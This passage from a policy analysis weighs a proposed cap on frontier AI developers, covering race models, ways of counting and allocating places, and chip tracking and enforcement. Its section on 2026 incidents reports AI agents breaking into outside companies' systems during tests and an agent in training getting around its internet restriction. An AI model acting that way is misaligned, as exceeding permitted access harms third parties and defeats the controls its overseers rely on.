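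Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

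s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI unsafe.

In this formula, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 take the same precautions as two teams with an enmity of 1. If a cap replaced ten commercial rivals with two national projects that feared each other five times as much, precautions would not change.

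The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead, because the runner-up then has less reason to gamble on overtaking it. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

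| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 17.4% | 37.6% |

These results illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of real danger. They show two situations in which adding a team doesn't raise the risk. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk stays at zero up to ten teams, though an eleventh would raise it to about 9 per cent. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls as the number of teams rises from two to five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. But each team also becomes less careful as the number of teams grows, and by ten teams this second effect is much larger.

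If µ is 1, so that recklessness gives a bigger advantage, these exceptions mostly disappear. The risk is then between 33 and 63 per cent with three teams, depending on what the teams know, and between 80 and 84 per cent with ten. The real value of µ is hard to judge, but if a delay of six weeks is as substantial as Amodei said, precautions can use up a good part of a lead.

In the table's model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about each other's progress. This seems to count against Schmidt's wish for every government to know where the others' AI systems are. But a government can know where a data centre is without knowing how good its AI systems are, and the model leaves out any agreement that shared information might make possible. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

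*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of disaster rise. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of building AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

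Whether governments should give firms more resources also depends on that critical number. Extra resources always speed up development, but when there are few firms they can also reduce the risk, because each firm spends some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This comes closer to an argument for a number cap than anything in Schmidt's interviews. In the same model, however, adding a government-backed project can make the race safer if the project puts safety ahead of speed, because private firms respond by being more cautious.

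*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of competition from the effect of having more chances of an accident. Each laboratory in the model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, but a laboratory that gets there early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan adjusts the danger so that extra laboratories would add no risk if they all kept to the same pace. Any increase in risk must then come from laboratories choosing to go faster.

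| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan took the 75 per cent figure for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute numbers. Removing one of three competitors lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, but binding all three to the best common pace lowers it by 69. When Gan starts instead from a 25 per cent risk for three racing laboratories, the common pace still reduces it to about 4 per cent.

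Four and five laboratories give the same result because with four, the laboratories are already going as fast as the model allows. Schmidt's scenario has five American places, which roughly matches the number of powerful American models he counted in 2026. A cap at that level would remove almost no developers, and on Gan's figures it would leave the American race as fast as it was.

Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of danger. Each laboratory may then slow down as others join, because it has a smaller chance of winning the prize, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five laboratories. Voluntary restraint by one laboratory helps much less than a binding rule. If one of three slows to the ideal pace, the others slow only partly, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

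Another remedy in Gan's model is for every laboratory to publish its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Most supporters of a cap would reject this remedy, and Gan cautions that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when firms put AI on the market. A firm that gains from being first may release too early, especially if the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait for a rival to go first and learn from what goes wrong. An extra competitor could therefore lead to an earlier or a later release.

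Experiments have so far added little evidence on how the number of developers affects safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's previous choice. The size of the gaps between developers may therefore matter as well as the number of developers, and a cap does not close those gaps.

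Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a similar game in groups of up to five. In each round, a safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves raise the chance that the winner loses everything. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as groups grew from three to five, and the pattern varied by model. Some models could state the rules but lost track of the score. The researchers call the results exploratory and do not claim to have measured the effect of adding a player.

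A regulator could change the incentives in these races without limiting how many companies take part. Drug companies compete intensely, but they can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials. Most AI precautions so far have been voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well they work over the long term.

### Bargaining and guarding

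Small groups have an arithmetical advantage in negotiations. If every party must be able to check on every other, three parties form three pairs, ten form 45 and thirty form 435. Agreement is also more likely when fewer parties can block it. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, three parties will all agree about 73 per cent of the time and ten about 35 per cent.

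The unilateralist's curse applies here in reverse, since any one party can spoil an agreement that needs everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, which has only five permanent members, each with a veto, who have repeatedly blocked one another's resolutions. Even the value of keeping the group small is open to dispute. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had a long debate about whether more nuclear powers would make the world safer or more dangerous.

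Restraint can fail even with two developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, firms that are tied both pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of safety research, but race if it is far ahead. Another equilibrium, in which they simply race, remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. A small number of developers would therefore do best to reach an agreement before their models are far ahead of what they know how to control.

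The companies have already shown what a small group can easily agree on. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes. They promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Six signatories were few enough to agree on audits, but a speed limit would have required each of them to give up more.

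Antitrust law can also discourage laboratories from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside frontier laboratories worry that cooperating with competitors will attract antitrust investigations. Reducing the number of laboratories would not remove that worry and might increase it.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several Western projects with one. One argument for merging them is that a single project would have no Western competitor to beat. Another is that it could combine all the West's computing power and build a longer lead over China, which would give it time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months, which currently leaves little time for this.

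One objection to merging the American projects is that China would probably react. It might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, which could shrink the American lead. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A single American project could also be slower because of bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause when one was needed. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race between the two countries.

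In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger reduces the number of teams and may increase the enmity between those that remain. Schmidt's ten nationalised models could also increase enmity, because a government might see losing the race as a threat to the country, whereas a company that loses a commercial race loses money.

Forethought also thinks competition within the West is less harmful than it first appears. Governments could regulate several companies, and teams inside one large project might still race each other. Rivals have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them seem responsible. They may also sell safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference.

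A single project could be easier to secure because it would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, and it could use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack sooner and try harder. If it became very large, it could have more staff and buildings for them to exploit than several smaller projects combined. A government willing to secure one project might also be able to secure several, or to make the companies pay for the same standard. Forethought still expects that one project's weights would be harder to steal. It thinks having one project would do more to keep the weights from minor thieves than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive.

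Forethought guesses that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It also puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks disaster is more likely could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still favour a merger. Forethought thinks that how well a project or group of projects is run matters more than the number of projects. Gan's figures support this view, since three laboratories under a good rule are much safer than two without one.

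### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic took several actions that nobody at either company had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that hundreds of agents had taken part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests the company had misconfigured. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

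Almost any cap would allow OpenAI and Anthropic to keep developing frontier models. They have more money, security staff and safety researchers than nearly all their competitors, but these resources did not prevent the break-ins. If a cap relies on a few rich companies to keep p low, it therefore also needs something else, such as inspections or penalties, to make that likely.

The incidents also suggest that the number of developers is a poor measure of how many chances there are for something to go wrong. In one test, a single company ran hundreds of agents, which acted together. Two leading companies had similar failures within a few months, as one would expect if developers share methods and blind spots. This weakens the assumption behind 1 − (1 − p)^n that developers fail independently.

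Outsiders played an important part in discovering what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. If there were fewer capable companies, fewer people might be able to notice and trace such an attack.

The incidents also offer some support for a cap. Once investigators had identified OpenAI, there was a known company to question, and it published a report and paused part of its training for two weeks. It would be much harder to get the same response from one of a thousand unknown developers. The incidents also don't show that smaller companies are safer. Their agents may be less able to break into other systems, but a company with few security staff is less likely to notice when they do.

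## What would be counted, and who would get the places?

The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face all came from one company. An inspector could have counted one developer, one or more models, or hundreds of running copies, so the effect of a limit of ten would depend on which of these it applied to.

### Models, developers, data centres or states

Schmidt counted models in his 2025 scenario and companies in his Abundance Summit forecast, and he divided both totals among countries.

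Models seem the natural thing to count, because a thief would steal their weights and an attacker would run them, but someone has to decide which models are at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the guide to a database kept by a nonprofit research institute, calls a model "frontier" if its training compute was among the ten highest when it came out. An older Epoch AI page used the top five. A ranking like this can't serve as a cap, because the top ten always contains ten models, however many exist. A cap of ten would need a threshold that an eleventh model may not cross.

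In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that regulators should focus on companies rather than models. Developers already update their models almost weekly, and future systems may learn continuously, so their weights would keep changing. Rules for a company could cover everything it builds, including models for its own use, as well as its research and security practices. Companies are also easier to count than models. But a cap on companies wouldn't limit the number of models, since ten developers could each own a hundred.

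Data centres are easy to see, but their number doesn't match the number of models or developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A laboratory with 1 million could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, used by Anthropic and Amazon, has the equivalent of about 700,000. A leading developer therefore needs several sites, and a single site can produce many models. Five companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a cap on sites would give them a large say in who could train models.

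Of the four, only states can sign a treaty. A limit by state would let each government decide how many developers to allow at home, unless the treaty limited that too. It would also need a rule for deciding a developer's nationality. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but has an American owner.

### Hard cases

New versions make models hard to count. Arena is a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Three new models joined its overall ranking in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site. Older versions often stay in use alongside new ones. Requiring a place for every version would force a developer to withdraw one product to launch another, but if updates shared the original's place, a developer could call any new model an update.

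One compromise is to count only new training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does this, and counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But further training can add a great deal of capability. Ball notes that it produced reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier but that many existing thresholds would not have covered. The compromise is also hard to apply. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, though it thinks both were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

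Fine-tuned copies, which people make by training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose, raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. If each copy took a place, hobbyists adjusting an open-weight model could fill all ten. But a developer could make a permitted model much more dangerous without needing another place if copies weren't counted. Epoch reports that discussions of the EU's rules favoured testing whether the change significantly alters the model's risk, which officials would have to judge case by case.

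A company may also keep its strongest model for its own staff or selected customers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A cap that counted only models on general sale would miss it, even though it has the sort of capability that a cap should confine. To include internal models, officials would have to rely on developers to declare them or find a way to inspect the company.

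Some products combine several models. PYMNTS describes a cheap Meta model, Muse Ember, that does repetitive work while a larger model plans. Officials could count the pair as one system or as two models. By combining models, developers may also be able to reach frontier capability without training a frontier model, which a count of individual models would not detect.

Models can also perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question. In July 2026, the top two entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* were both Claude Opus 5, at different effort settings. A threshold based on training compute would treat the two entries alike, since the training compute was the same, but one based on test scores could count one setting and not the other. Officials would therefore have to specify how much computing power to allow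 in the test, and a wealthy user could later exceed that amount.

### Where to draw the line

Legislators have mostly chosen which models to regulate by training compute, which is easier to measure than danger. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add other models to the category (European Commission, 2025). According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. Any number of developers may exceed the threshold if they meet these obligations.

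Scholefield and colleagues note that California's SB 1047 would have set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the governor vetoed the bill. The state's later law, SB 53 of 2025, uses the same threshold. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a treaty proposal with a threshold of only 10²¹ FLOP.

A fixed threshold soon falls behind the frontier. Epoch finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold set at the frontier would be only a tenth of frontier compute after about 17 months. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

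Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, each tenfold size range received about ten times as much compute in total as the range below it, so models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90 per cent. They also assumed that the largest run would usually take between 5 and 50 per cent of a year's training compute. For each size range, their program drew models at random until the models had used up that range's share of compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying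 assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

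When Kumar and Manning applied the method to the years 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell within their intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because they built the model using the same years. Their database also covers only notable models, so the true counts are probably higher.

Epoch's May 2025 forecast is similar, at around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80. Epoch's most recent list of existing models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from mid-2025, has 33 entries, plus 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 45 by the end of that year. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Epoch has not confirmed either of the two models Kumar and Manning expected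 above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

Developers often don't publish their training compute, and Epoch estimates some of it from test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

A threshold can instead move with the frontier. Regulators might cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Under that rule, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, though the 90 per cent intervals range from about 6 to 35. Epoch, which doesn't count further-trained versions separately, projects 11 models in 2030 for the same threshold in its main scenario, and 3 and 56 in its others.

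Simple arithmetic based on Kumar and Manning's assumptions explains why their forecast is so steady. Suppose the largest run takes a share L of the year's training compute, and the threshold is the size of that run divided by r. The number of models above the threshold is roughly:

N = ln(r) / L

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so the number of models depends on how concentrated training is, not on how fast it grows. If L is 16 per cent, the middle of the assumed range, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run gives 14 or 15 models. A threshold at about a fifth gives ten, but it would give 32 if L were 5 per cent and three if L were 50 per cent.

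Even then, the result would be ten new models each year. To keep the total at ten, developers would have to retire old models as quickly as they released new ones. A relative threshold would also exempt models from the cap without making them safer. If someone trained a model with more than five times Grok 4's compute, Grok 4 would fall below a threshold set at a fifth of the largest model's compute, but it would be just as capable as before.

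Officials would have to keep raising the compute threshold to hold the number of models near ten, but they would have to lower it as algorithms improved to keep dangerous models above it. Training compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Counting developers gives a number nearer ten. Epoch's 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

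### Filling Schmidt's ten places

At the end of 2026, the five American places would be fairly easy to fill. Epoch's data on chip use covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Microsoft, Nvidia and newer companies such as Thinking Machines Lab would be among those left without a place.

China has more than three candidates. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports a November ranking by the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE that includes models from about eleven Chinese developers, led by Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. On Arena's ranking for web development, however, the best Chinese model is from Alibaba. Epoch AI counts these four companies, ByteDance and MiniMax as China's six most notable AI companies. A limit of three places would force the Chinese government to shut down or merge frontier work at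 several large companies.

Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are plausible holders of the two remaining places, but neither has a model in the top ten of Arena's overall or web-development rankings. Giving them places would admit weaker developers while excluding stronger Chinese ones.

| Places | Likely holders | Others with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Five American | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Microsoft, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab |
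| Three Chinese | Moonshot and two of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | ByteDance, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu and others |
| Two elsewhere | Mistral, Cohere | Aramco of Saudi Arabia, or a joint project of several countries |

If the places went to models instead, very few companies would fill them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had six of the top ten models in Arena's overall ranking for 23 to 29 November, Google had three and Meta had one. OpenAI had none, although Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked two of its models second and third in the world a month earlier. In Arena's web-development ranking, OpenAI had four of the top ten, Anthropic three, Google two and Alibaba one. Arena measures what users prefer, and many of the scores are too close to separate, so small changes in the test could decide who got a place.

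National quotas would spread the places only slightly more widely. If places went to the five highest American models and the three highest Chinese models in Arena's overall ranking, Google would get three, Moonshot two, and Meta, Anthropic and Alibaba one each. The list would also go out of date quickly. Two of the top ten models had changed since IT之家's report for 9 to 15 November, though the same three companies made all ten models in both weeks.

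### Ways of allocating the places

The simplest method is incumbency, which gives the places to whoever leads when the cap begins. A newcomer must then wait for a vacancy or buy a permitted developer. Who gets a place could depend heavily on the starting date. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, at least six months sooner than Dario Amodei and many others had expected any Chinese model to. A list drawn up that spring might have excluded Moonshot. Unless holders had to requalify, a company that fell behind could keep its place indefinitely. Expelling a company for breaking the rules would also be painful if it had as many users as OpenAI, which has around a billion.

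National quotas favour the governments that receive them, since each can choose its own permitted developers. This method is closest to Schmidt's scenario. A newcomer would have to persuade its government to replace an existing holder, or hope for a new treaty if its country had no places. A government could quickly replace a company that fell behind. But if a company broke the rules, other countries would have to rely on its government to punish it. Taking away the country's place instead would turn the company's offence into a dispute between states.

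An auction, in which companies would bid for places and governments would collect the money, would favor the richest bidders. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, while China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Without subsidies or separate national auctions, American companies would probably win most of the places. A newcomer with a cheaper method but little money would need investors willing to pay for a place before it had shown that the method worked.

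If developers could resell their places, one that fell behind would have a reason to leave. But a rival might buy the place to keep it empty, so the rules would need to require holders to use their places. Short leases would bring places back to auction regularly. The authority could also take a large deposit from each developer and keep it if the developer broke the rules, which would give the authority a penalty short of expulsion.

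Safety qualification would give places to developers that met a standard. This would reward careful companies and let newcomers qualify on the same terms as anyone else. Ball proposes a voluntary system without a cap, in which private bodies overseen by government certify developers, and certified developers get protection from some lawsuits. But if fourteen developers passed under a cap of ten, officials would have to rank them by safety or find another way to exclude four. Existing tests can't measure safety precisely enough for such a ranking. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe.

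Under this method, a developer would lose its place if it failed a later inspection, but not if it fell behind in capability. Inspectors might hesitate to fail a developer whose products many businesses and public services used. They would also have to avoid basing the standard on what the existing holders could already do.

A consortium would hold one place for several companies or governments. Those too small to win a place alone would gain most, and a newcomer could join by contributing money, chips or researchers, as in the Oxford memo's joint project. Members could replace the managers if the project fell behind, and could cut off the access of any member that broke the rules. Closing a consortium that broke the rules would punish even members that had done nothing wrong, so members would have good reason to oppose any penalty.

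Whichever method governments chose, a developer that lost its place would still have its model. The authority would have to order the company to delete the weights, transfer them to another permitted developer, or keep running the old model under supervision without training a new one. Deletion would be the most decisive option, but customers would lose the service and inspectors would have to verify that no copies remained. A transfer would preserve the service, but under a cap on models the transferred model would still take up a place, so removing the developer would not make room for a newcomer.

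## Could governments detect and stop developers outside the cap?

A company that lost its place under the cap, or never had one, might try to train frontier models anyway. The chips and data centres it would need are much harder to hide than software, so most enforcement plans start with them. Governments would find the chips, gather large clusters in data centres that inspectors can visit, check what the chips are doing, and respond to violations.

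The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

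This draft treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, so it has no places for permitted developers. But a number cap would impose a near halt on developers outside the ten, and would need most of the same means of detection and enforcement.

### Finding the chips

The difficulty depends on how many chips a forbidden training run needs. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic. A run of C operations that lasts T seconds therefore needs:

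number of chips = C / (10¹⁵ × T)

The table applies this formula to runs of 100 days. Its last column gives the MIRI researchers' opinion of how easily governments could find clusters of roughly 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Finding a cluster of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 120 | Difficult |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 1,200 | Unclear |
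| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 58,000 | Easy |

A cap that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be much easier to police than MIRI's proposed halt. A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Large clusters are conspicuous because they use so much power. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 12,000 of them draw more than 8 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations and transmission lines that supply big sites, and the heat those sites give off. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use enough electricity to disguise a data centre.

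New chips are easier to track than old ones, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. For chips already sold, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers. The danger depends on the number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total, so governments could not just wait for new chips to outnumber old ones.

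American export controls are the best evidence of how well such enforcement works in practice. The United States requires a licence to ship advanced chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rule on a large scale. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by 2025. A developer with 100,000 of them in one place could do eight 10²⁶ FLOP training runs at once. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays a Bloomberg report, operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and American officials believe smugglers have already brought in more than that.

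In the court cases, sellers usually sell the chips to a company in a country that needs no licence, and that company sends them on. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, the order contained 216, more than 13 times the number that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep without inspection.

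A much larger alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion of servers, sold to a company in Bangkok that supposedly wanted them for data centres in Thailand. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to run the servers. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plans in a friendly country are an opportunity, not a reason for suspicion.

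Prosecutors have had some success. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of newer Nvidia chips. But the shipments in the Lui case allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, at least two years before his arrest. A developer can train a model in a few months, so a prosecution this slow would punish the supplier long after the model was finished.

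Smuggling also makes later controls harder. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no sales or financial records for investigators to follow. A chip sold openly with a tracking device would be easier to account for than one smuggled to evade a ban.

### Chip-location rules

A chip could instead report where it is. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other device has. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For example, if the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

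The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check the location of advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but that the Act was not yet law. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

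The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who has a doctorate in physics and co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for American audits.

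The Chip Security Act leaves the method open, with options ranging from location signals to site inspections and statements by the companies. In the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the inspections are described as "periodic" but not required to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them.

The larger problem for a worldwide cap is that the rule would cover only chips that leave the United States, not the millions of chips inside it or those that Chinese companies make. A location signal also shows only where a chip is, so inspectors would still need to find out what it was computing.

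### Gathering the chips in monitored data centres

MIRI's draft would require owners to keep any set of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them. They would give an international agency a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Nobody could move chips without 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

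Owners could keep their property. Large data centres would stay where they are, under private control. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely, as many companies already do with computers they rent from a cloud provider.

Under a cap on frontier models, the limit on cluster size could be far higher than 16 chips. If the threshold for a frontier model were 10²⁶ FLOP, governments could leave clusters of a few hundred chips alone, along with most of the universities and small companies that own them. Governments would have to lower the limit if developers learned to train frontier models across many small clusters or with much less compute.

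The agency would also need to know who was using the chips, since a developer outside the cap might rent them. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department took a first step in November 2026 with a rule to keep Chinese companies from using overseas clusters large enough to train advanced models. A cap would require similar checks on every customer worldwide, including American ones.

No international agency exists to keep such a register or send inspectors. Governments might also refuse to open military sites. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, but admit that other countries might think this unfair. In Schmidt's scenario, these lighter checks would apply to almost everything that mattered, because all ten data centres would be under military guard.

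### Checking what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that operators have accurately described the work they declare, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

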